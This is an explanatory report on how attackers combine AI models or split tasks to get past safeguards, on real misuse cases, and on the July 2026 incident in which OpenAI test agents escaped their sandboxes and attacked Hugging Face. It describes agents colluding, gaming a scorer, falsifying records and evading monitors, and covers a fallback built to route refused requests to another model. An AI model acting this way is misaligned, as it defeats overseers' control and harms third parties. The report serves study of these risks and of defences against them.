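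Glukhov and colleagues tested the measure on multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry that stand in for dangerous knowledge. They kept only questions that a safety filter flagged, and used the same filter to guard the target model. Small open-weight models served as the attacker. With Mistral 7B as the attacker, splitting the biology questions leaked 0.95 on average, compared with 0.43 for PAIR, an automated jailbreak method. For an attacker who starts by guessing among four options, those figures would correspond to a final confidence of about 81% and 55%. Splitting set off the filter about once in three attacks, while PAIR set it off more than once per attack. For chemistry, the advantage over PAIR with the same attacker was not statistically significant.

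The paper then calculates how much less useful a model would be if its developer prevented the leakage. Suppose the developer guarantees that no single answer will leak more than a chosen limit on average. The developer can keep this guarantee by having the model give the real answer only some of the time and a blank reply otherwise. The chance of a real answer is then the limit divided by the most that any answer could leak. If the worst answer leaks 1 unit and the limit is 0.1, the model answers one request in ten.

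An attacker can ask many questions, and under the paper's simplest assumptions, ten answers can leak ten times as much as one. To keep the total below 0.1 over ten answers, the developer must limit each answer to 0.01. The model then answers only one request in a hundred, and honest users who ask about the same subject get blank replies too.

Glukhov and colleagues also prove that any method that gives this guarantee must cause some loss to honest users. The loss is greatest for people whose legitimate questions resemble dangerous ones, such as vaccine researchers. But the proof concerns a worst-case guarantee, and a developer can avoid part of the loss by accepting some leakage or answering vetted researchers more freely. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a service cannot tell which requests come from the same person, and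 attackers can keep trying, it cannot reliably stop split tasks without wrongly blocking many honest users.

### What later studies found with newer models

Jones and colleagues queried their strong models in April and May 2024. Claude 3 and Llama 2 are now several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. Later studies have replicated the basic finding with newer models.

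Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, objected that earlier experiments used questions that strong models would answer anyway, or answers that people had to check by hand. They looked for questions that weak models got wrong, models with safeguards refused, and strong models without safeguards could answer. Of 4,800 candidates, 50 biology questions remained. They measured uplift against what the weak model achieved alone.

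A later revision of the study includes OpenAI's GPT-5. Asked the questions directly, GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3% of the time, because it refused almost everything. The best of four jailbreak methods raised that to 18.7%, while two versions of decomposition reached 45.3% and 50.6%. Some of decomposition's correct answers were luck, since the questions were multiple-choice and the weak model alone did about as well as random guessing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro refused less, and jailbreaks worked slightly better on it than decomposition, reaching up to 88.7% compared with 82.0%.

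Splitting a task therefore seems to help attackers most against the models that are best at refusing. A developer that strengthens its model's refusals may see far fewer jailbreaks succeed in testing, but hinder an attacker with a second model much less. The study also tested whether splitting helps models reason. On questions the strong model would answer directly, splitting made the results worse, so the gain on harmful questions came from getting answers the model would otherwise have withheld.

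In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether combining two models becomes more dangerous when the stronger one is more capable. They used one fixed procedure to split 600 harmful goals into harmless-looking questions and recombine the answers, changing only the model that answered the questions. Four AI judges compared the results. Within Alibaba's Qwen3 family and Google's Gemma3 family, larger models tended to produce material that was more useful to the attacker.

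How a model refused also mattered. DeepSeek's model refused 11% of the questions outright, the most of any model tested, and its answers were comparatively unhelpful when recombined. GPT-5.2 refused fewer than 2% outright but partly refused 19%, and it was still among the more useful models. A partial refusal can still contain information that helps an attacker who combines it with other answers.

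Liao and colleagues also prove a mathematical result about this risk. Let *R* be the probability that the combined answers produce a forbidden result. Let *R*\* be the same probability for an ideal model that perfectly reproduces the patterns in its training data. If the attacker asks *k* questions, and Δ measures how far the real model's answers are from the ideal ones on average, then

|*R* − *R*\*| ≤ √(*k*Δ/2).

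With five questions and Δ = 0.02, the two probabilities can differ by at most about 22 percentage points. As a model improves and Δ shrinks, its risk must approach the level that the training data supports. If the data lacks what is needed to produce the harmful result, that level is low and a better model does not raise it. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every improvement makes combinations more dangerous.

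Agents that use software tools show the same pattern. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) built 253 harmful tasks, such as data theft and financial crime, and found that leading agents refused whole tasks far more often than the individual parts of those tasks.

None of these studies includes GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which came out afterwards. They would probably also answer many harmless parts of a harmful task, because GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 did and because honest customers need those answers. We do not know how much an attacker could achieve with them or how soon their developers would notice.

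### Training an open-weight model on harmless answers

In the experiments so far, the attacker needs the strong model for each new task. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether open-weight models become permanently more dangerous when trained on a strong model's harmless answers. The researchers, several of whom work at Anthropic, compared the trained models' written responses to eight chemical weapons tasks with those of a strong model without effective safeguards.

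They report the share of the gap between the two models that the training closed:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (strong model's score − score before)

For example, if the open-weight model scored 2 before training and 3 afterwards, and the strong model scored 4, training would have closed half the gap. Training Llama 3.3 70B on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet closed about 39% of the gap between the two models. Training it on answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus closed 71% of that gap, so the same open-weight model became more dangerous when another developer released a stronger model with safeguards.

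Safeguards that limited the attacker to harmless answers removed about a third of the gain. The model closed 34% of the gap when the researchers trained it on harmless answers, compared with 51% when they trained it on a similar set of harmful ones. But using a newer strong model increased the gain by more than the safeguards reduced it.

These percentages describe written instructions, and the trials with novices showed that good written answers may not lead to success in physical laboratory work. An AI judge graded the instructions. It agreed with human experts on 88% of a sample of comparisons, but it lowered the score for only about half of the mistakes the researchers had deliberately inserted.

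A developer would have difficulty stopping this method. After training, the attacker can run the open-weight model privately and no longer needs the guarded one. To prevent the attack, the developer would have to restrict answers to many ordinary chemistry questions or find out more about the people who ask them. Either measure would place the burden on honest users that Glukhov and colleagues described.

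### Is safety a property of a model?

*AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology in March 2024 by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that nobody can answer questions about safety by looking at a model alone, with a few exceptions. Whether an answer is harmful depends on what someone will do with it, and the person asking decides how much of that to disclose. Berkman Klein Center (2024) quotes their comparison of a model that nobody can misuse to "a computer that can't be used for bad things".

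Measurements from the experiment by Jones and colleagues support this argument. To write code with a hidden flaw, the attacker asked Opus only for an ordinary working program. An inspector who read every answer from Opus would have found nothing objectionable. The researchers concluded that it is more useful to treat safety as a property of the whole "ecosystem" of available models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) similarly notes that risk depends on specialised abilities, tools and how systems work together, as well as on a model's size.

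Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system or its use, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either kind entirely. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, so the two positions are closer than their titles suggest. They differ mainly on how much protection a developer can expect from changing the model.

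The experiment may exaggerate the problem because the attacker might have got the harmless part elsewhere. Suppose another freely available model solves the treasure hunt's ciphers 60% of the time. A newcomer could combine it with the older model and find the prize 48% of the time without using the company's chatbot. The chatbot would then add 24 percentage points to the newcomer's chance, rather than 68.

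This kind of comparison contributed to OpenAI's decision to release its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They found that the retrained model might let people do slightly more in biology than other open-weight models did, but that it was not a substantial advance.

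Attackers today also have a much better "weak" model than Llama 2. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. A better weak model makes the pair more capable, but it can also make the strong model less necessary.

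The objection is stronger for some tasks than for others. In the flawed-code experiment, Haiku helped Llama 2 70B almost as much as Opus did, so the attacker may not have needed a leading model. In the chemistry experiment, Kaunismaa and colleagues also trained the open-weight models on public textbooks and on the models' own answers. Neither helped much, and in some cases the models got worse. So the guarded model's answers contributed something those sources did not, although a different open-weight model might have provided it too.

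Another objection is that difficult tasks may not divide into a hard, harmless part and an easy, harmful one. If locating the prize were the hard part and the older model managed it only 5% of the time, the pair would succeed in 4.5% of attempts instead of 72%. Kothamasu and colleagues warn that tasks in existing tests might not split cleanly, because the parts could still reveal the harmful aim or fail to match how a real attacker would work. They designed their own tasks to be divisible, so their results apply to tasks that can be split and don't indicate how many dangerous tasks can be.

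This limits what we can infer about biological weapons, where much of the difficulty may be physical work that neither model can do. The objection is weaker in cybersecurity, because finding a flaw in a program is difficult and defenders ask for help with it every day.

Refusals still help, even though an attacker can work around them. They stop someone who wants a complete plan from one chatbot. An attacker who combines models has to run a second model, find a workable way to divide the task and notice when the combined result is wrong. In the experiments, Llama 2 13B's refusals nearly ruined the attempt to combine it with Opus, and DeepSeek's outright refusals left the attacker with less to combine.

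Combining models takes less effort when software does the planning, as it did in the automated experiments. Still, a measure that stops less capable attackers is worth having even if it cannot stop the best ones. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that testing one model cannot establish whether people can misuse it, but refusals and other changes to the model can reduce how often they succeed.

### Testing and monitoring combinations

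Developers already test versions of their models that do not refuse, which partly addresses the problem. In the treasure hunt, if such a version of the chatbot could both solve ciphers and locate the prize, it would probably do at least as well as the pair. The company would learn from that test that its model was dangerous, but it could still make the mistake of assuming that refusals had eliminated the danger. Developers are therefore most likely to overlook a combination when they assess their safeguards, or when the second model has a specialised skill that the first one lacks.

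A developer could check its safeguards with an uplift study of the kind Meta's framework allows. Both groups would have a good open-weight model that does not refuse, and only one group would also have the developer's safeguarded model. Jones and colleagues recommend continuing such tests for as long as a model is in use, because each new model, whoever releases it, creates new combinations. Testing with a few of the best open-weight models would cover much of the risk.

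Monitoring can also help if a developer can link requests to the same person. Brown and colleagues tested a monitor that stores each user's most suspicious requests and judges them together. They measured how reliably it ranked a harmful user above a harmless one, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. With a large open-weight model as the judge, the score rose from 0.71 for individual requests to 0.86 for users. Attackers could still cause many false alarms by hiding their requests among harmless ones. Liao and colleagues developed a small program that searches separate conversations for requests with the same hidden aim, even when the requests seem to be about unrelated topics.

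In the 2025 version of their paper, Jones and colleagues suggest looking for harmful results where they appear. A site that hosts public software, for example, could use a strong model to search new code for deliberate flaws. This would not catch results that attackers use privately, such as a malicious script they run themselves. Attackers can also run an open-weight model on their own computers, where no developer can see its answers. A developer can then observe only the harmless requests they send to the guarded model.

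## Recorded misuse that used several models or tools

Attackers have used the methods from these experiments in real operations. They have split work into harmless-looking parts, and when one model refused a request, they have sent it to another company's model. Most of the evidence comes from developers' threat reports, which can cover only the misuse that developers detect, so these cases do not show how common such misuse is.

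### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using its models to break into computer networks, and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

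The group had built its own software around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. After a person chose a target, the software used Claude to divide the attack into technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and assigned them to other copies of Claude. It stored the results, so an attack could continue over several days.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. This figure measures Claude's share of the labour and doesn't show how much uplift it gave the attackers. People approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to breaking in, using stolen passwords and choosing which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

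Nearly all the tools were ordinary open-source programs, such as network scanners and password crackers, that security professionals use to test their clients' defences. Most of the group's own programming went into connecting these tools to Claude. The group's advantage therefore came from combining many tools with one company's model rather than from any new hacking technique.

Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, so there was little to trigger Claude's refusal training. Anthropic eventually noticed the campaign because the activity was so sustained, peaking at several operations per second. It then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and warning targets.

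Claude also made the group's work harder because it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. People therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle is probably smaller now, given GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Zero Energy a year later.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported that the same way of working had spread to every type of attacker the company had investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anyone can now download attack software that does much of what the group's own tools did.

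### Operations that used several companies' models

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) identifies the use of several models as a growing trend. One group, probably based in Russia, used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video generators. Another group asked ChatGPT how to automate more of its work with DeepSeek, but OpenAI could not confirm whether the group did so.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. In October 2025, shortly before she became prime minister, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan the campaign. The model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. Investigators then found the campaign's hashtag and matching cartoons on several websites. The user's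 reports also mentioned experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen models on local computers, but OpenAI could not verify this or tell which models, if any, had replaced ChatGPT in the campaign.

In April 2026, Anthropic found a Chinese company that ran more than 20 dating apps and used a different model for each kind of work. Over two weeks, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages as some 4,700 invented people, and at least 25,000 real people talked to them. A smaller model from another company suggested replies for paid workers, who handled tasks such as live video calls. A third model made profile pictures. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app. Anthropic notes that nobody could have detected the deception or the payment scheme from a single conversation.

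A biology case that began in May 2026 most closely resembles the experiments with two models. Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would change the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer its models. The platform's developers had built a fallback that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model.

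Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The developers later wrote an automatic test for the fallback, which failed if a prohibited request reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the code because the developers described it as a remedy for excessive refusals. Anthropic could see the blocked requests and the routing code, but not what the competitor's model answered. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and such research can also help people develop vaccines.

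Google can observe more than the use of its own model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Gemini, the group's own research and the work of Mandiant, the Google business that investigates break-ins. Mandiant can find evidence on a victim's network whichever model the attacker used, though the attack may leave no sign of which one. A later edition covers misuse of both Gemini and tools from outside Google, according to Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence*.

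### Why a test before release would have missed this

A test before release could have revealed part of the danger in the espionage campaign. A test like Zero Energy can show whether a model can carry out most of an intrusion. But Zero Energy ran without safeguards, so it could not show whether an attacker could get past them with a false identity and a series of ordinary-looking tasks. A refusal test would not show this either if its prompts openly asked for something harmful.

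In the biology platform case, Claude's classifier blocked the requests it was supposed to block, so a test of Claude's safeguards would have correctly found that they worked. Only a test that included the competitor's model could have revealed the remaining risk.

Many of the thresholds developers set describe attackers by skill, such as a novice or an expert team. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compared a year of real AI-assisted attacks with a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. They found patterns that challenge the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication, or the number of techniques used, indicates how much risk the attacker poses. A threat model that starts from the attacker's skill could therefore underestimate a beginner with good software.

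### Monitoring across conversations and accounts

After release, an AI developer can look for patterns that a single request does not reveal. An Iranian malware developer divided projects into small web-programming jobs and used free Claude accounts in 16 one-person organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic admits its safeguards worked less consistently when the user later split the work into smaller sessions.

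To detect some misuse, a developer has to compare different users as well as one user's conversations. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), an earlier version of the study by Brown and colleagues, gives the example of people who use AI to get remote jobs under false identities. A request for help with a CV or an interview is normal, so the developer may recognise the scheme only when it compares many applicants.

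Monitors that examine a whole sequence of requests do better on split tasks than monitors that judge each message alone. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) compared the two approaches using nine models as the monitor. On the ranking scale that Brown and colleagues used, where 1 is perfect, seeing the whole sequence raised all nine models' scores, by between 0.033 and 0.089. With Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the score rose from 0.904 to 0.968. The harmful requests came from the same collection that earlier researchers had used to establish this effect, so the result is better evidence that seeing the whole sequence helps than of how much it would help in real use.

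False alarms were a larger problem. The monitors flagged between 15% and 57% of harmless sequences that closely resembled harmful ones, although the target was no more than 10%. Suppose a service has 100 attackers and 10,000 honest security researchers whose work looks similar. If a monitor flags 90 of the attackers and 30% of the researchers, staff will have 3,090 people to investigate, and 97% of them will be innocent. A developer could require more evidence before closing an account, but that would give some attackers more time to work.

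*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a system that searches for coordinated attacks with less computation. The system stores each new request alongside earlier requests with similar meaning. In rare cases, it sends a suspicious group to a second monitor, which judges whether the requests form one attack. In simulated traffic, the system detected more attacks than a standard monitor, detected them earlier, and refused fewer harmless conversations. It added little delay to most requests. The researchers still concluded that the system "helps to catch but does not solve" distributed misuse.

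Both approaches require the developer to store people's requests. Some business customers pay for zero data retention, which means the developer does not store their conversations. A company handling trade secrets has good reason to want this, but the biology platform used such a service to hide its requests. Anthropic now considers some data retention necessary to provide advanced biological abilities safely.

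Investigations also give the developer access to sensitive material. In one biology case, a researcher who had told Claude the identities of toxins asked it to keep them vague in official progress reports. Anthropic regards such disclosures as useful for defence. An honest scientist whose work resembles a threat could lose confidentiality in the same way.

### Identity checks and shared warnings

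Identity checks could make monitoring more accurate by letting the developer consider a person's employer and purpose. They work less well when attackers use somebody else's account. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks using only stolen API keys, codes that let a program use a customer's account. The activist switched between keys, which mixed the attacks with the owners' ordinary traffic, and got into the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets. An identity check would have confirmed that the keys belonged to real customers.

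According to Anthropic, people affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities without permission. When Anthropic banned those accounts, they quickly moved to a second set. A criminal group defeated automated identity checks on exchanges and online marketplaces. Stricter checks would make such operations harder but would also require honest users to hand over more personal information.

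Companies can recognise more attackers if they share what they find. In 2025, Anthropic exposed an influence operation in a detailed public report, which OpenAI says allowed it to link the operation to an actor it had banned the year before. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to an account in Kenya that produced political posts in batches of 50 and presented them as spontaneous public opinion. Anthropic also told the other companies whose models the dating network used.

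These warnings came after the operations had started. Companies usually exchange indicators, such as internet addresses and account names, which attackers can replace. Anthropic shared its findings on the biology platform with other AI companies and governments, and worked with partners to take down the network that gave the platform access, but the operator soon returned. Detecting operations earlier might require companies to compare users' requests, which would expose many more innocent conversations. One company could then recognise the missing half of a suspicious task that another had seen.

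### When the work moves to an open-weight model

Sharing warnings cannot reveal what attackers ask a model that they run on their own computers. One consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards and runs on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant and ended Claude's help with design and programming. Anthropic also found a Chinese military researcher who used Claude to develop targeting software and connected the software to a privately hosted model.

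These cases support the view that monitoring fails once part of the work moves elsewhere. But the users in both cases needed Claude throughout a long period of development, which gave Anthropic a chance to find them. Attackers also keep returning to hosted models even when they have alternatives. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns from China that relied on ChatGPT, although OpenAI had earlier found that people doing similar work preferred local Chinese models. OpenAI could not determine why these two campaigns used ChatGPT instead.

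Moving to a weaker model can also reduce the help an attacker gets. In another case from May 2026, a researcher planning work on dangerous bird flu viruses exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. Anthropic's classifiers had confined the work to two of its weakest models, which the company estimated provided mostly clerical help. That reduction will matter less as open-weight models improve.

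Monitoring therefore closes part of the gap for attackers who need a hosted model repeatedly, if the developer notices them before they have what they need. It does little against someone who needs only a few harmless answers or can do the whole task locally. Threat reports probably make monitoring look more successful than it is, because they omit people whom developers never notice.

### Defences outside the model

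Security measures at the target can work whichever model an attacker uses. Anthropic found that none of the cyber operations in its September report depended on an entirely new kind of technique. The attackers used stolen passwords and deceptive emails, and exploited unpatched devices and exposed services. Organisations can reduce these risks by installing security updates, replacing exposed passwords and closing services they do not need.

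AI leaves defenders less time to respond. Anthropic describes breaches that took two to three hours. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to monitor whether security products recognised its malware and to rebuild the malware until they no longer did. Another group found more than a dozen possible zero-day flaws in network equipment within a month. The equipment's owners cannot patch such flaws straight away, so they also need ways to limit the damage after a break-in.

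Google reports finding a zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI and planned to use widely. It says its early discovery may have prevented the attack.

Other companies can also interrupt an operation after a model's refusal fails to stop it. In the campaign against Takaichi, the user reported that social media platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. OpenAI found hardly any audience for the posts that remained. The most-viewed cartoon it found on one art-sharing site had 108 views. OpenAI's evidence was incomplete, and the posts might have failed even without the removals. But the platforms could remove the accounts without knowing which model had helped write the posts.

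## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No malicious user took part, so this was not misuse. The incident matters here because a test of a dangerous capability caused harm, and because agents that OpenAI meant to test separately acted as a group.

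### How the test led to a break-in

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of known software flaws that OpenAI later also used on Astra. Each agent receives a program with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof of success. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. The benchmark's creators meant every program to be exploitable through its intended flaw, but they estimate that 30 to 40% are not.

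OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran the agents without the cyber safeguards it uses in its products. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct internet connection. But the sandboxes shared an internal service that supplied software packages. In May, an agent that was missing a file used this service to leave a note asking other agents for it. In July, agents used the service as a message board and also reached the internet through it.

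The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and obtained records of about 1,300 agent runs. They found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

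The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, read some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access to several groups of computers. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. KQED reported that the company detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help.

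OpenAI connected the attack to its own test only on 20 July, after an alert about its research computers, where agents running another unreleased model had gained administrator access. That model belonged to the same family as Astra, although Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

### Why the agents attacked

The agents could find the right answers without Hugging Face. In a summary of the METR report, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, explains that the agents found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task within four hours. However, they had read the paper that describes the benchmark, and they reasoned that the automatic scorer would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They were wrong, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how a flag was obtained.

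METR inferred that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on a search for solutions. METR based its inference on the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Such reasoning does not always reveal a model's real goals, but in this case it fits what the agents did, since they had spent days trying to deceive the scorer before they turned to Hugging Face.

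Agents also joined to help one another. Of 533 agents already active on the message board, more than 90% quickly joined the attack, even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help the others. One agent concluded that the activity was malicious and did not take part.

Unsolvable tasks and earlier training both contributed to the incident. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded cheating during training. In one exercise, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original got access to the original, copied it and received a reward for the correct result. This kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

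METR's findings about motive are less certain than its count of agents and messages. The investigators could not question the main model. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of the records. They found that Sol often adopted an agent's point of view uncritically, which may have made their account too charitable.

OpenAI also chose the dates and agreed on the seven questions that the investigation would cover, and it could remove non-public information from the report. Some commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the online forum LessWrong objected to calling such an inquiry independent. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It said OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

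### The assumptions that failed

OpenAI had assumed that sandboxes without a direct internet connection would contain the agents. But the agents could reach the shared package service, which had internet access. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI blocked a route that agents had used to take control of the service. It resumed the cyber tests on 7 July, and within about a day agents had found another way out. Because these tests measure a model's ability to find new flaws, repairing known ones is weak protection.

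OpenAI had also assumed that the agents would work separately. Suppose an agent working alone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping. If 20,000 agents work independently, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%, but on average only two will escape. If one of them can post its method on a message board, the other agents can follow. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so an escape was worth planning for even if each agent was very unlikely to manage it.

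METR judged that the agents, working together, reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run. Testing one agent can therefore underestimate what many copies of the same model could do for an attacker. OpenAI's later trials of Astra partly address this by allowing up to 64 helper agents, but about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI now expects criminals to build such groups deliberately, which would be misuse.

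The third failure was in monitoring. OpenAI had concentrated on monitoring the work it considered riskiest instead of every run in which a model could use tools. Yet a hacking test with the safeguards switched off is dangerous by design. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that watching agents' logs closely is "101 of agent monitoring" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

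Better monitoring would not have been enough, because staff had already seen several warning signs:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had made the package service crash, staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. The leaders responsible for the response did not recognise the significance of the messages between agents.

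OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of these signs could have led to an earlier response. More alerts would have helped only if the people who received them had been prepared to stop the test.

Anthropic and Meta have also reported agents escaping from sandboxes in internal tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its own cyber tests, including attempts to create false online identities. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. Before its investigation at OpenAI, METR had urged companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers examine the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

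### The training pause and new isolation rules

OpenAI stopped running ExploitGym on 20 July and halted all training and use of the internal research model on 25 July. According to Forlini, the two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for good results) was the first time OpenAI had paused part of its AI development over safety concerns. The company restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August but kept some smaller experiments on hold.

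OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but it wrote in its announcement that the incident and Astra's possible Critical rating had made the work more urgent.

Under the new rules, high-risk code must run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates the code from the physical machine. Two independent sets of network controls surround it, so a single failure should not open a route to the internet. OpenAI is also developing tools that use its own models to attack these barriers regularly. These measures are a better response to the July failure than another repair, because they rest on the assumption that agents will keep finding new flaws.

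### Monitoring agents and their messages

OpenAI's expanded monitoring of training and tests starts with simple detectors that inspect the model's internal activity as it writes each piece of text. The detectors pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated reviewers, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

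OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its new system detecting something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the work if they cannot. A response within an hour would have been fast enough to interrupt the 13-hour spread through Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI estimates that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

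OpenAI estimates that monitoring requires about 20% more computing, which would add about $200,000 to a test in which running the models costs $1 million. That is a lot to spend on a precaution that will usually find nothing, so a developer under pressure to release a model will be tempted to monitor less.

Monitoring also depends on accurate records. METR found that agents had deliberately falsified some recorded results of their actions in about 7% of the records it examined. These cases were all small, obvious experiments and part of the effort to deceive the scorer rather than people. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed altered the records its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be correct if OpenAI's graders and monitors use different records from those METR received.

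Reading a model's reasoning may become less useful as models improve. The OpenAI system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The detectors that inspect internal activity offer some protection because they do not rely on what the model writes.

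OpenAI is also expanding its training and tests for agents that interact, to make them better at resisting messages from unverified sources. These tests are more relevant to the July incident than another test of agents working alone, because many of the agents joined the attack after reading requests from other agents. OpenAI also plans to treat unauthorised coordination between agents as a reason to alert senior staff. Its August report described the plans but gave no results.

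### The decoy-target test

To find out whether Astra would behave as the July agents had, OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks. It placed decoy targets in the surrounding security systems and checked whether a model attacked them instead of solving its assigned task. OpenAI reported on 1 September that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, and that Astra never did.

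This is a large difference, and the test closely resembles the situation that led to the attack. But a model that recognises a decoy may leave it alone without being any safer in a real network. On 9 September, six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not prove the model is reliable across settings. It advised readers to consider the results alongside the evidence that the model recognises tests.

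A test that finds no attempts can also miss rare failures. If a model made no attempts in 300 independent tests, its true rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, 1,200 agents would make about 12 attempts, and one successful agent could share its method with the rest. In another OpenAI simulation, using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was still flagged for serious misbehaviour, though it received about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol.

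OpenAI's September description of the decoy test does not mention messages from other agents. A model that ignores a decoy when working alone might still join an attack that hundreds of other agents have already begun.

### Would production safeguards have prevented the attack?

OpenAI believes the safeguards it used in its products at the time would have prevented the incident. It bases this on three checks made afterward. The classifiers used for ordinary customers would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym work as unsafe. A separate model that reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product cut the tendency to attack surrounding systems to less than 1% of its previous level.

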